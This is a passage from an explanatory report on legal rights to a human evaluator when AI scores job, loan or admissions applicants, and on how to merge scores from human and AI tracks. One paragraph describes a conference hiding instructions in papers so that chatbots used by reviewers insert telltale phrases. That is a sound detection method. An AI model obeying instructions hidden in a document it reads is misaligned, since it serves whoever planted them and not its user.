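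Before using the software, the business must explain how it would make decisions about people who opt out. The California Privacy Protection Agency added this duty after public comments so that people would know what happens if they opt out, according to its *Final Statement of Reasons and Updated Informative Digest*. Dana might learn that a recruiter will phone her, but the business doesn't have to tell her how many people its recruiters pass, how long they take, or how it will compare her result with everyone else's.

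Section 7221 sets no standard for the alternative process. The recruiter may ask different questions, mark more harshly and have no training in interviewing. The closest thing to a guarantee of quality is the ban on retaliating against people who opt out. The California Consumer Privacy Act, the law behind the regulations, also forbids businesses to give people a different level or quality of goods or services because they used their privacy rights. A lender that sent everyone who opted out to the back of the queue might break this ban. The ban also protects Dana from a manager who holds the "Requested by human" tag against her. It probably doesn't protect her from a mode effect, such as recruiters being harsher than the software, because the company isn't punishing her for her request.

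The section may even make a mode effect harder to detect. Once Dana has opted out, the business must not process her data with that software, and it must generally wait 12 months before asking her to reconsider. The business might want the AI to score her recruiter interview just to check whether the two tracks agree. Read literally, the section could forbid that check, although the agency may not have meant to prevent an audit that doesn't affect her application.

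### When a California business can refuse

A business doesn't have to offer the opt-out if it lets people appeal to a human reviewer instead. The reviewer must know how to interpret the software's output, consider any information the person sends in, and have the authority to overturn the decision. A bank can therefore offer rejected borrowers an appeal and refuse every request to opt out of the software. Section 7221 also doesn't require an employer to keep a job open until an appeal is over.

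A second exception covers employers and, for admissions, schools and universities. They don't have to offer an opt-out or an appeal if they use the software only to assess how well a person would do the job or the course, and if it "works for the business's purpose" and doesn't unlawfully discriminate. A similar exception covers software that allocates work or sets pay. Dana's employer could therefore refuse her request if it believes its AI interviewer meets these conditions.

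The word "solely" may exclude some employers from the hiring exception. The regulations don't count a person's interest in finding another job as part of their performance at work, so software that also predicts which applicants will soon leave may not qualify. The exception also doesn't cover promotion, demotion or dismissal. An employer that uses software to decide on dismissals must therefore offer employees an opt-out or an appeal, but it may offer neither to applicants it uses software to reject.

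The agency's first draft required a business that relied on the hiring exception to evaluate the software beforehand, and to adopt policies and training to ensure it worked and didn't discriminate. The final version requires only that the software work and not discriminate, a change the agency made to simplify compliance. The agency also dropped a duty to notify people after an adverse decision, so a rejected applicant has to remember the notice from before the interview. The draft also covered software that only helped a person decide. CalChamber (2025), a business lobby, complained that the agency was inventing opt-out rights that weren't in the statute, and argued for limiting them to decisions made without human involvement, as the final version does.

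Much depends on what "works" means. In Privacy International's test, Talenteria's software gave ten identical CVs scores on both sides of a cut-off, but one could argue that it worked because it was better than chance. If regulators decided that software works only if it predicts job performance at least as well as the company's recruiters do, the hiring exception would become a kind of comparability requirement, because an employer could refuse opt-outs only after comparing its AI with its recruiters. The regulations don't define "works", so the first enforcement cases may settle its meaning.

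### Colorado's review after rejection

Colorado's older privacy law lets consumers opt out of automated profiling for decisions on matters such as lending, housing and insurance, but it doesn't cover job applicants. The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* covers them but has no opt-out. For decisions from 1 January 2027, it instead lets people ask for "meaningful human review and reconsideration" after an adverse decision, "to the extent commercially reasonable".

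Colorado's right applies to more software than California's. The Colorado General Assembly's official summary, *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026), describes a law about software that materially influences a decision. The bill it first considered covered any scoring or ranking that affected the outcome more than trivially. A recruiter who relies partly on an AI score would therefore probably trigger the duty in Colorado, but not in California if the recruiter also reviewed the other evidence. Zweifel-Keegan (2026), in *A view from DC*, a column for the privacy professionals' association IAPP, calls the two states' thresholds "vastly different".

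Colorado also makes businesses tell people, within 30 days of an adverse decision, what part the software played. According to the law firm Lathrop GPM, the reviewer must be trained, consider the relevant primary evidence, know enough about the limitations and main factors of the software's output to judge it, and not default to that output. The reviewer must also have the authority to override the decision. California requires much less of the recruiters who handle its opt-outs.

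Colorado's standard still governs only how the reviewer works, so two trained reviewers could both follow it and disagree about Dana. It also doesn't specify which pass mark they should use. A reviewer who thinks Dana's interview deserves a 6 by human standards could pass her because the software's cut-off is 6, or fail her because a 6 from the software corresponds to a 7 from a person. Dana can ask the business to fix inaccurate data, such as a job missing from her employment history, but the law doesn't require the business to correct "opinions, predictions, scores, or protected evaluations".

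A company with 40,000 applicants might also argue that reviewing thousands of rejections isn't commercially reasonable. People can't sue over this, because only the state's attorney general can enforce the law. If a violation can be fixed, the attorney general must normally give the company 60 days to fix it before taking action.

The law replaced a stricter one that Colorado passed in 2024 and never put into effect. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) notes that the new version drops the old one's extensive requirements for risk management and impact assessments. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, sued over the old law in April 2026. Mills (2026) reported in *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit* that enforcement was still suspended in October.

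The details of the new law depend on rules that the attorney general was still drafting in October. *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* (Crenshaw, 2026), written on behalf of the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, asked for at least twelve months between the final rules and the first obligations, a grace period, or staged deadlines. The attorney general's office had offered only to concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations" at first, which Crenshaw considered too vague to plan around. The privacy group EPIC and two consumer organisations asked for stronger rules. As a result, when applicants rejected in early 2027 use their new right, few companies may know how to honour it.

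### Europe and New York City

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right not to face a decision that rests solely on automated processing and has legal or similarly serious effects, with exceptions for contracts, explicit consent and decisions that other laws authorise. Where a business relies on consent or a contract, people can still ask for human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a credit agency's score can itself count as an automated decision if lenders rely on it heavily. The EU therefore looks at how much weight a score carries, which is closer to Colorado's approach than California's. But Article 22 doesn't require the person who intervenes to be as accurate as the software.

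The UK loosened its version of Article 22 in the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. Businesses may now let software make most decisions alone, as long as they tell people about it, let them comment, and give them a way to contest the decision and obtain human intervention. Tighter limits remain for sensitive data, such as health information. The change moves the UK from a qualified ban towards a right of appeal, so Dana would usually reach a human evaluator only after the software had rejected her.

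The EU's Artificial Intelligence Act classes many recruitment systems as high-risk and requires employers to assign people with the right competence, training and authority to oversee them. It doesn't let applicants opt out of AI evaluation, but it gives people a right to an explanation of the system's role in certain decisions. These duties were due to start in August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them to December 2027 at the latest.

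New York City's Local Law 144 requires employers who use automated hiring tools to tell candidates how to request an alternative selection process. But the city's rules don't require employers to provide one, as Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt (2026) point out in *Do job seekers value procedure in AI hiring only for error correction?* The law also requires an independent bias audit, which compares the tool's results by sex and by race or ethnicity. The audit covers only people the tool assessed, so it wouldn't reveal whether recruiters were harsher on candidates who got an alternative process.

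### The higher standard in disability law

American disability law comes closer to regulating the result. Under the Americans with Disabilities Act, an employer must choose and give tests so that the results of a person with impaired sensory, manual or speaking skills reflect the ability the test is meant to measure rather than the impairment, unless the test is meant to measure the impaired skill itself. Lovett draws almost the same distinction between target skills and access skills. If Dana is hard of hearing and the AI interview measures how well she follows synthetic speech, the employer can't defend the score by pointing out that everyone had the same interview.

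Under the rules for admissions and licensing exams, testing organisations must also offer an exam designed for people with these impairments at equally convenient places, and as often and as promptly as their other exams. If this standard applied to hiring, a human interview held three weeks after the AI interviews had finished would fail it.

But these protections cover only people with disabilities. An employer can refuse an accommodation that would cause it undue hardship, and an applicant may have to reveal a disability to get one. The protections also don't require anyone to check that the two tracks agree. Dana's employer could assign her a patient recruiter who measured her skill accurately, and send the other people who opted out to one who marked everybody down.

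| Law | Can a person avoid the AI beforehand? | Can a person get human review afterwards? | Standard for the human |
|---|---|---|---|
| California regulations | Yes, unless an exception applies | Only if the business offers appeals | None for the opt-out; appeal reviewers must understand the output |
| Colorado SB 26-189 | No | Yes, if commercially reasonable | Training, primary evidence, no defaulting to the software |
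| GDPR, Article 22 | Yes, with exceptions | Yes, where consent or a contract allows automation | No standard of accuracy |
| UK law since the 2025 Act | Rarely | Yes | No standard of accuracy |
| EU AI Act | No | No, but a right to an explanation | Competence, training and authority |
| New York City Local Law 144 | May ask; employer may refuse | No | None |
| Americans with Disabilities Act | Sometimes, as an accommodation | No general right | Results must reflect the skill being tested |

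### Is the right for correcting errors?

Whether the laws should require more of the human track depends on what the right is for. One possible purpose is to let people correct the software's mistakes. A human track that makes more mistakes than the AI would defeat that purpose.

Aziz Huq, an American law professor, examined this argument and others in *A Right to a Human Decision* (2020), which mainly concerns decisions by public bodies. Huq concludes that no general right to a human decision is justified by accuracy, by people's interest in taking part and receiving reasons, by the need for individual consideration, or by harm to others. Huq would usually prefer a right to "a well-calibrated machine decision", which a person could enforce in court. Software is well calibrated when outcomes occur about as often as it predicts, so if it gives a group of applicants a 70 percent chance of doing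 the job well, about 70 percent of them do.

Accuracy alone gives the right only limited support. Suppose, for example, that 5 percent of qualified applicants stammer. The AI wrongly rejects half of them but only 8 percent of other qualified applicants, while recruiters wrongly reject 20 percent of each group.

| Who sees a recruiter | Qualified applicants wrongly rejected |
|---|---|
| Nobody | 10.1% |
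| Only people who stammer | 8.6% |
| People who stammer and a fifth of the others | 10.9% |

The right helps people who stammer in both cases, since it lowers their risk from 50 to 20 percent. But if many other people also use it, the employer makes more mistakes than it would with no human track, because those people raise their own risk from 8 to 20 percent. They may never find out. An employer that wanted only to reduce errors would limit the human track to people whom the AI judges inaccurately, or fix the AI.

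A practical weakness of Huq's alternative is that someone has to check the calibration. An applicant can't tell from one rejection how often the software is right. Colorado's 2024 law would have made companies assess the impact of their systems, and California's first draft would have made employers evaluate theirs before relying on the hiring exception, but both states dropped these duties. An individual's right to a human evaluator at least doesn't depend on anyone testing the software.

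Calibration is also an average. Software can be right about 70 percent of the people it gives a 70 percent chance and still be consistently wrong about the few of them who stammer. Better testing could detect this error if the affected group is large. For people with a rare condition or an unusual career, there may be too few cases to detect it, and a human evaluator who can listen to an explanation may be the only practical remedy.

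### What job seekers want from it

If applicants wanted human involvement only to correct errors, they should value it more when the software makes more errors. Wang and colleagues tested this by showing 1,919 American job seekers eight pairs of imaginary hiring systems each and asking which one in each pair they would prefer to be evaluated by. The systems varied randomly in who made the decision, what share of qualified applicants they wrongly rejected (10, 20 or 30 percent), and whether they offered an explanation, an opt-out, an appeal or an independent bias audit.

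| Change to the system | Average rise in the chance that people chose it |
|---|---|
| Wrongly rejects 10% instead of 30% | 28.5 points |
| A human decides, with AI help, instead of AI alone | 27.2 |
| Human re-review after rejection (appeal) | 15.6 |
| Human option from the start (opt-out) | 12.9 |
| Meaningful explanation | 12.8 |
| Independent bias audit | 6.8 |

People had to pick one system from each pair, so the average system was picked half the time. A 12.9-point effect means that people picked systems with an opt-out about 56 percent of the time and those without one about 44 percent of the time. Putting a human in charge of the decision affected their choices about as much as cutting wrongful rejections by two-thirds.

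The value of the appeal and the opt-out hardly differed between the 10 and 30 percent error rates. The researchers had decided in advance that a difference of up to 5 points would be negligible. Both values passed an equivalence test with that limit, and would have passed with a limit of 3 points.

This result is striking for the appeal. If people believed that an appeal would reverse half of all wrongful rejections, they would expect it to save 5 of every 100 qualified applicants at a 10 percent error rate and 15 at a 30 percent rate. People valued a 20-point cut in errors at 28.5 points, so the appeal should have been worth about 7 points in the first case and 21 in the second. That 14-point difference is far outside the limit that Wang and colleagues set. Human involvement was even worth slightly less at the highest error rate (23.9 points) than at the lowest (28.5), although this result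 depended on the statistical model.

The opt-out is harder to interpret because the researchers never stated how accurate the human alternative was. Someone who assumed the recruiter was wrong 15 percent of the time should have avoided the human when the AI was wrong 10 percent of the time and strongly preferred the human when the AI was wrong 30 percent of the time. The value people placed on the opt-out stayed steady, which suggests that most of them weren't comparing error rates this way. They may have assumed that the recruiter would err as often as the AI. If so, opting out wouldn't reduce errors, and they wanted the option for another reason.

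Wang and colleagues conclude that people value these procedures partly for their own sake, but also offer other possible explanations. Respondents may have doubted that an appeal would work in a company whose software was so bad, or taken the offer of an appeal as a sign that the company was more careful than they would have guessed from its error rate. People comparing two lists of features may also have counted the rows marked "Available" without considering how the features worked together. The choices were hypothetical, and the appeal and the opt-out had no drawbacks, whereas a real applicant may wait days for a recruiter.

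The respondents came from the online platform Prolific, so they don't represent all job seekers. The results are still compatible with the experiment in the Philippines, where most applicants who had a choice took the AI interview, because people can want the option to opt out without planning to use it. A low opt-out rate therefore doesn't show that applicants would be content to lose that option.

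### Being heard and treated with respect

People may want a human evaluator because they want to be heard. *The Right to Contest AI* (Margot Kaminski and Jennifer Urban, 2021) argues for a right to challenge AI decisions, modelled on due process, the American legal tradition that lets people answer the case against them. This view favours appeals over opt-outs, because people who appeal have a decision to argue against. It also suggests that the reviewer must listen and be able to change their mind. California's appeal exception, as written, meets this standard because the reviewer must consider what the applicant sends in.

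A company can make people feel heard without helping them. Wang and colleagues cite research from 1990 in which people judged a procedure fairer if they could speak, even when they spoke too late to change the decision. An employer could take advantage of this with a polite appeals office that never overturns a decision. Regulators could guard against such abuse by asking how many appeals succeed, although a low rate might also mean the original decisions were good.

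Others object to automated judgment because it seems disrespectful. In several studies that Wang and colleagues cite, people affected by automated decisions complained of losing their dignity or being treated as a data point, and doubted that software could consider their circumstances. This objection would apply even to an AI that never made a mistake. It would also justify offering a human track that was somewhat less accurate than the AI, just as a patient may refuse an effective treatment.

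But a human decision isn't always respectful. A recruiter may spend a few seconds on a CV, or end an interview as soon as an applicant fails to meet a requirement. In the Philippine experiment, more applicants felt they had suffered gender discrimination after talking to a recruiter than after talking to the AI. If the right is meant to ensure respect, the law should require recruiters to give applicants time and attention, which an opt-out alone doesn't do.

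### Escaping a single system

Another argument for the right applies when many employers buy the same software. Kathleen Creel and Deborah Hellman argue in *The Algorithmic Leviathan* (2022) that one arbitrary decision may not wrong anybody much, but that arbitrary decisions become a serious problem when the same system shuts the same people out of a wide range of opportunities.

Suppose ten employers use the same AI, which wrongly rejects 10 percent of qualified applicants and treats a person the same way every time. All ten will reject the same one in ten. Now suppose each employer instead has a recruiter who wrongly rejects 30 percent of qualified applicants, independently of the other recruiters. The recruiters make three times as many mistakes, but all ten would reject only about six qualified applicants in a million.

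Real recruiters share some prejudices, so their mistakes overlap and the true figure would be higher. Some AI systems also give the same person different scores on different days. But buying AI from different suppliers may not help much, because different language models tend to rank candidates similarly and make the same marking errors, so a person who does badly with one may do badly with most of them.

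This argument is compatible with comparability, because both tracks could measure the same skill equally accurately and still make their mistakes about different people. The two conflict when an employer makes its tracks agree by showing recruiters the AI's score or training them to copy it. The scores would match better, but Dana would no longer have a reason to ask for a human evaluator.

### The case for equal treatment

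Recruiters disagree with one another and with their own earlier judgments. Critics can cite this against a right to a human evaluator, but the argument is weaker than it sounds. Applicants who opt out knowing that recruiters are inconsistent are taking a risk with their own applications, as they are entitled to do in other parts of life. But their choice may also put other people's applications at risk, which is a more serious problem.

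Generous marking by human evaluators matters more when places are limited. If a lender approves everyone above a fixed standard, a generous loan officer on the human track does not directly harm applicants on the AI track. The employer Dana applied to has only three posts, so if her recruiter marks her a point too high, she may get a post that would have gone to Omar. Omar could have asked for a recruiter too, which makes the arrangement fairer than if the employer had offered the option only to Dana. But he would have needed to know that recruiters marked higher, and neither California nor Colorado requires the notice to include that.

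According to *Colorado Legislature Passes Major Rewrite of Landmark AI Act, Shifting Compliance Focus*, some legal analysts consider the state's human review standard potentially unworkable in high-volume consumer credit, and counterproductive for fair-lending compliance. Their concern about fairness is justified if loan officers reverse rejections more readily for some groups than for others, or if only well-informed borrowers ask for a review. The lender would then have introduced a difference that its software didn't make. It could find out by recording who asks, who succeeds and why. It needs the same records to know whether the reviews correct mistakes.

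The law also limits how an employer can correct scores when it finds a gap between its tracks. American civil-rights law forbids employers to adjust employment test scores, or use different cut-offs, on the basis of race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. Converting everyone's AI scores to the recruiters' scale with one formula doesn't break this rule on its face. Using a separate formula for women or for applicants of a particular national origin would, even if a study had shown that the AI underrated them. To correct the underrating, the employer would have to change the interview or the scoring for everyone, or stop using the AI.

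## How should people from both tracks be compared when humans and AI share the decision?

An employer that lets applicants opt out of AI scoring has to merge two lists of scores. Suppose it has 100 jobs and 1,000 applicants. An AI scores 800 applicants, and recruiters score the 200 who opted out. Scores on each track follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, but the recruiters' scores average half a point higher. The recruiters may be more lenient, the applicants who opted out may be stronger, or both.

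### One pass mark for both tracks

The simplest rule is to hire the 100 people with the highest scores. That gives jobs to 64 people from the AI track (8 percent of that group) and 36 from the human track (18 percent). Whether this is right depends on where the half-point comes from.

| Cause of the half-point gap | Jobs the AI track should get | Jobs the human track should get |
|---|---|---|
| Stronger people opted out | 64 | 36 |
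| Half that, half lenient recruiters | 72 | 28 |
| Lenient recruiters only | 80 | 20 |

If the recruiters are simply lenient, people on the AI track lose 16 jobs under a single pass mark. This rule is the easiest to run, but its errors harm people assessed by the harsher track.

In 2026, ICML, a large machine-learning conference, used a common standard for two review tracks. Authors could either forbid reviewers from using language models or allow limited uses, such as understanding a paper and polishing a review. Humans judged the papers on both tracks, so the comparison was between AI-free and AI-assisted reviewing, not between human and AI judges. Authors required AI-free review for 29 percent of the 23,918 main-track papers.

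*Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (Kim, Deng and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which the conference randomly chose a tenth of the papers whose authors had allowed AI and moved them to the AI-free policy. It accepted 27.0 percent of the 1,686 papers it moved and 26.5 percent of the 15,191 others. Allowing for chance, AI-free review could have changed the acceptance rate by anything from an increase of about 3 points to a decrease of about 2. On a six-point scale, the average score was 3.31 for the moved papers and 3.32 for the others. In a second comparison, 940 papers each had some reviewers randomly assigned to the AI-free policy and others to the policy that allowed AI, and the average scores under the two policies differed by 0.002.

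These results suggest that a common standard is reasonable for the conference, but they are weaker evidence about interviews. Dana may talk differently to a recruiter than to an AI, while a paper stays the same whoever reads it. The experiment also left out papers whose authors had insisted on AI-free review. In addition, the two policies differed less in practice than intended, since 22.5 percent of reviewers under the AI-free policy admitted in an anonymous survey to using a language model. Papers on the AI-assisted track could also have some AI-free reviewers, although Kim and colleagues found similar results whatever the mix.

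### Converting the scores

The employer could instead convert one track's scores to the other's scale. If it subtracts the whole half-point from the recruiters' scores, it will hire 80 people from the AI track and 20 from the human track. That is correct only if the recruiters' leniency explains the entire gap. If stronger people opted out, the errors now fall on the human track, where up to 16 people lose jobs they should have had.

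To subtract the right amount, the employer has to know the mode effect, and measuring it usually requires assigning some volunteers to a track at random. ICML told authors that it would use randomised assignments to monitor reviewers' scores under its two policies, and that it would "act to compensate" if it found systematic differences. It also hid each paper's choice from reviewers and the people who oversaw them, so that they couldn't make their own adjustments.

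To convert scores between the tracks, the employer has to run a study and may have to repeat it when the software or the recruiters change. The conversion should correct only for the difference in scoring. It should not adjust for what an applicant's choice of track suggests about them, which the firm does in one case of Jabarian and Reshidi's model.

### A separate quota for each track

Danish universities avoid conversion by keeping two rankings. They rank all applicants by high-school grades, and applicants can also ask to enter a second quota, in which people assess them. A matching procedure then uses both rankings to offer each applicant one place, in the highest programme on their list that will admit them. Neither ranking uses AI, but the arrangement resembles an opt-out, with a formula as the default and human judgment on request.

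Unlike Dana, who gives up her chance on the AI track when she opts out, a Danish applicant who asks for human assessment keeps their place in the grade ranking and gets a second chance. The Danish design therefore favours people who know about the second quota and have time to apply through it.

Nielsen, Raaschou-Pedersen and colleagues (2025) found in *Trading off performance and human oversight in algorithmic policy* that students admitted through the human quota were older and had lower grades, but were more likely to graduate. The assessors' judgment may explain only part of this result, since earlier Danish research they cite suggests that the quota attracts strong students more than it identifies them through careful screening.

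Nielsen and colleagues then simulated rejecting the lowest-ranked tenth of students in every programme, ranked either by the human assessors or by a prediction model that used only grades from before admission. The students the model would have rejected were less likely to graduate than those the assessors would have rejected, by at least 6.5 percentage points overall and at least 9.8 points in the grade quota. The model might still do badly with applicants the universities had rejected, because nobody knows whether they would have graduated. Human assessors may also care about more than graduation.

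A quota doesn't require putting the two tracks on one scale, but someone has to decide its size. Reserving 20 of the employer's 100 jobs for the human track has the same result as subtracting the whole half-point. The quota also stops matching demand as soon as people change tracks. If 100 people move from the AI track to the human one, 300 people compete for 20 jobs and 700 for 80. The success rate is then 6.7 percent on the human track and 11.4 percent on the AI track, although the applicants are no better or worse than before.

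*Screening AI-equipped applicants* (Qian and Yu, 2026), a theoretical paper, offers a way to set the size. It studies an employer that hires most people on their credentials but lets some of those who fall short compete through a report, such as a cover letter or a take-home assignment. Neither track is defined by whether a human or an AI does the judging, unlike the tracks in this example. But the two tracks share a fixed number of jobs, so each person hired through a report takes the place of the weakest person who would otherwise have been hired on credentials.

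In one of Qian and Yu's numerical examples, people hired through the report are each worth at least 6 to the employer and spend at most 1 on producing it. They displace people worth about 4.5 on average, so the average gain per swap is at least about 0.5 after subtracting the applicant's costs. The second track would stop being worthwhile if the reports were costly enough or the newcomers weak enough.

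AI can make the second track less useful because it lets some applicants polish their reports with little effort, and the employer can't tell those applicants from good ones. As applicants' ability to polish varies more, the best policy in the model moves towards hiring on credentials alone, though a small report track can still capture nearly all the remaining benefit. This assumes that, among people with the same credentials, skill at polishing a report is unrelated to skill at the job.

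By the same logic, the employer should set its human quota by moving jobs between tracks until the last person it hires on each is equally good. But to know when that happens, it has to compare a person scored by a recruiter with a person scored by the AI, which the quota was supposed to make unnecessary.

### Assessing everyone both ways

If a human and an AI assess every applicant, nobody has a missing score and no scores need converting between tracks. Virginia Tech does this with its admissions essays. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (2026) describes a larger example in peer review, where the AAAI-26 conference gave every main-track paper one clearly labelled AI review alongside its human ones. The system reviewed all 22,977 papers in less than a day. In a survey, authors and committee members preferred the AI reviews on some points, including technical accuracy.

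If both a human and AI assess every applicant, the human assessments are the main expense. Half-hour interviews with 300 applicants would take 150 hours, so an employer that bought an AI interviewer to save that time would save none of it. People who object to AI evaluation would also no longer be able to avoid it.

A less demanding version has the AI interview everyone and lets people judge the results. *Quantifying the Benefits of AI-Assisted Recruitment* (Aka, Palikot and colleagues, 2025; previously titled *Better Together*) reports two experiments on the recruitment platform micro1, where two of the researchers work. In the first, 1,108 applicants for technical jobs completed an AI interview. Recruiters shortlisted candidates using either CVs alone or CVs plus the AI's report. A hiring manager then interviewed the finalists without knowing which recruiters had picked them. About 46 percent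 of those chosen with the AI's report passed, compared with 29 percent of those chosen from CVs alone.

The second experiment is closer to a real hiring process. Of the 34,493 people who applied for a junior engineering job, the platform sent 8,957 straight to recruiters and invited 25,536 to an AI interview first. Recruiters picked 35 finalists from each group. The hiring manager passed 19 of the 35 from the AI group and 12 of the 35 from the other, a difference of 20 percentage points. With so few finalists, the true difference could be anywhere from slightly negative to over 40 points. The AI group was also nearly three times as large, which gave its recruiters more people to choose from. By one of the researchers' estimates, that alone could explain 4.5 of the 20 points.

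The 19,133 people who never completed the AI interview lost out. Recruiters could still have shortlisted any of them, but in practice ignored them. They made up three-quarters of the group, so proportional selection would have given them about 26 of the 35 places. Their CV scores averaged only 1.4 points out of 100 below those of people who finished.

As far as anyone knows, most of these applicants hadn't asked for a human. But a recruiter who sees AI reports in only some files could treat Dana's file the same way. An employer can reduce this risk by having recruiters shortlist from each track separately, then giving all the finalists a last interview with someone who doesn't know which track they came from. That interviewer can correct mistakes about the finalists but can't help a good applicant who missed the shortlist.

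### AI first, with a human appeal

Under the fifth design, the AI decides and a person reconsiders only the cases that applicants challenge. Suppose 1,000 qualified people apply and the AI wrongly rejects 200 of them. If 10 percent of the 200 appeal and reviewers reverse 60 percent of those 20 rejections, 12 people pass. The other 188 remain rejected, so the share of qualified people wrongly rejected falls only from 20 percent to 18.8 percent.

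| Share who appeal | Wrong rejections reversed | Qualified people still rejected |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 12 | 18.8% |
| 50% | 60 | 14% |
| 100% | 120 | 8% |

Increasing appeals would correct more wrong rejections than improving reviewers would. If reviewers reversed every wrong rejection they saw but still only 10 percent of wrongly rejected people appealed, 18 percent would remain wrongly rejected. To halve the errors with the original reviewers, 83 percent of wrongly rejected people would have to appeal.

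Unqualified people appeal too. Suppose another 1,000 applicants are unqualified and the AI correctly rejects 800 of them. If 10 percent of those rejected appeal and reviewers mistakenly pass 15 percent of the appeals, 12 unqualified people get through. Including the appeals from qualified applicants, reviewers have then handled 100 appeals and granted 24, half of them by mistake. The employer would see that 24 percent of appeals succeeded, but that rate doesn't show how many of its original decisions were wrong. It also leaves out the 200 unqualified people the AI passed, because no one appeals those decisions.

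Appeals take little reviewer time because reviewers look at 100 cases rather than 2,000, but the wrongly rejected people who don't appeal bear almost all the errors. An employer could instead use the same 100 reviews on rejected applicants who scored just below the pass mark, where the AI's mistakes are likely to be most common. These applicants would then get a review without needing to know they could ask for one.

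Real appeal rates can be as low as the one in the example. American health insurers often require approval before a treatment, and patients can appeal if the insurer refuses. *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024*, by the health-policy research organisation KFF, covers private plans within the public insurance scheme for older people. Patients or their doctors appealed 11.5 percent of refusals, and insurers fully or partly reversed 80.7 percent of those, so appeals changed about 9 percent of all refusals. These figures don't show how many of the refusals involved AI.

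People who didn't appeal may have had weaker cases. But if reviewers would have reversed even a quarter of those refusals, that would be another 22 percent of all refusals, more than twice the share that appeals reversed. Appeal success rates also vary by type of insurance. KFF's *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* reports rates between 43 and 67 percent in three markets.

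In Texas, people rescore software-scored exam answers on request. By July 2025, schools had sent back fewer than 1 percent of the more than 3 million reading tests, and the scores changed on 28 percent of the tests sent back, News-Journal reported. Software also scores the state's speaking test for English learners. The Texas Tribune reported that review raised 13 percent of the reviewed scores on that test in one year and 9 percent in the next.

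The price of an appeal also affects who makes one. Ben Jones, the principal of a Dallas high school where most students come from low-income families, thought few parents there would risk the $50 that Texas charges if a score doesn't change. The Dallas district paid for the requests instead, so its students' chance of correction depended on the district's budget and not on how wrong their scores were.

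### When the reviewer can see the AI's score

An appeal reviewer usually knows what the AI decided. A recruiter on the human track may know too. If the software has already scored Dana's CV and her recruiter has seen the score, the recruiter's judgment partly reflects the AI's.

Suppose Dana needs a 6.5 to pass. The AI gives her a 5 because it mishandles her speech, while a recruiter who hadn't seen that score would give her a 7. If the recruiter sees the 5 and settles on the midpoint, Dana gets a 6 and fails. The AI's error has decided the outcome even though a human reviewed her.

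This is hard to detect because seeing the AI's score can make the recruiter more accurate on average. Suppose applicants' ability has a standard deviation of 1, and the AI and the recruiter each make independent errors that also have a standard deviation of 1. If the recruiter averages the two scores, the standard deviation of the error falls to 0.71, but the correlation between the recruiter's scores and the AI's rises from 0.5 to 0.87. An employer checking comparability would conclude that its tracks agreed very well, when the correlation rose only because the AI's score makes up half of the recruiter's. People who opt out because the AI is wrong about them lose much of the benefit of opting out.

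How far people follow a score they can see varies a great deal. The most direct test is an experiment at a selective American university, described in *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (Lee, Alvero and colleagues, 2026). It covered 19,545 applications in the 2022 admissions cycle, and admissions officers saw a score from 1 to 10 next to each one. The researchers built two models that were about equally accurate overall but gave different scores to 73 percent of applicants, and they chose at random which model's score to show.

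Among applicants whose two scores differed, the university admitted 4.4 percent of those whose officers saw the higher score and 4.0 percent of those whose officers saw the lower one. This difference of 0.4 percentage points could easily be due to chance. The two scores typically differed by about two steps on the ten-point scale, yet admission rates were similar, so the officers apparently didn't follow the scores closely. However, the data are also compatible with a difference of about 1.1 percentage points, which would raise an applicant's chance of admission by more than a quarter.

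Every officer saw a score from one of the models, so the experiment can't show how they would have judged the applications without any AI. They might have used the score to decide what to read first, as the university intended. The two models were also trained on many of the same materials that officers read, including grades and essays. In the recruitment experiment by Aka and colleagues, the AI's report contained new information from an interview, and recruiters responded by shortlisting people with lower CV scores and better interview ratings. One plausible explanation is that people rely more on a score when it reflects information they can't check themselves. If so, a reviewer who reads only the AI's summary of an interview will be less independent than one who watches the recording. On micro1, the report linked to a video and a transcript, but recruiters usually didn't open them.

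Lee and colleagues review studies in which overriding the software sometimes improved decisions and sometimes made them worse. Child-welfare workers in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, reduced the racial gap in reports chosen for investigation from 20 percent under the algorithm alone to 9 percent. But in Kentucky, judges who overrode a recommended bail default were harsher on Black defendants than on comparable white ones. An experiment also found that people monitoring an algorithm were less likely to step in when its recommendations were least accurate. Aka and colleagues cite research in which managers who overrode job test scores hired people who left sooner.

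In a 2022 article, Ben Green made a broader criticism of policies that rely on human oversight of government algorithms. Green surveyed 41 such policies and argued that people generally can't do the job the policies give them. The policies can then make matters worse by making a flawed system seem safe and shifting the blame to the person who was supposed to catch its errors. Green proposed that agencies should have to produce evidence that the oversight works before they adopt an algorithm.

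The Allegheny workers show that some people can correct software, so Green's claim doesn't hold everywhere, but it rightly puts the burden of proof on those who rely on human review. Colorado, for example, bars reviewers from defaulting to the software's output, but a company can't tell from the rule alone whether its reviewers comply. It could find out by copying the admissions experiment, hiding the AI's score from reviewers in a random half of appeals and comparing how often they reverse the decision. If they reverse 60 percent without the score and 30 percent with it, the score is affecting their decisions. The company would still need data on later job performance, or another outside measure, to learn which group's decisions were more accurate.

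A reviewer who can't see the employer's AI score may still use another AI. Kim and colleagues ran a sample of the ICML reviews through a program that detects AI-written text. It classified 52 percent of reviews for papers on the AI-free track as human-written, compared with 37 percent on the other track. Such programs make mistakes, but the survey answers suggest that some of the AI use it detected was real. The conference also hid instructions in the papers on the AI-free track that would make a chatbot insert particular phrases. This method flagged only about 1.5 percent of the reviews, and the conference rejected 497 papers submitted by reviewers it had caught. An employer that asks its recruiters to write up interviews may not notice if they paste their notes into a chatbot and ask whether the candidate should pass.

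### Waiting for a person

A human track can disadvantage people by being slower. Suppose 66 of the 300 people competing for three jobs, including Dana, ask for a recruiter, and the recruiter can interview six people a day. The AI finishes its interviews on the first day, but the recruiter needs 11 working days. If the hiring manager fills the jobs at the end of the first week, the recruiter has seen only 30 of the 66. The other 36 have no chance, however good the recruiter's judgment is. Someone who opts out therefore has less than half the chance of an equally good person on the AI track.

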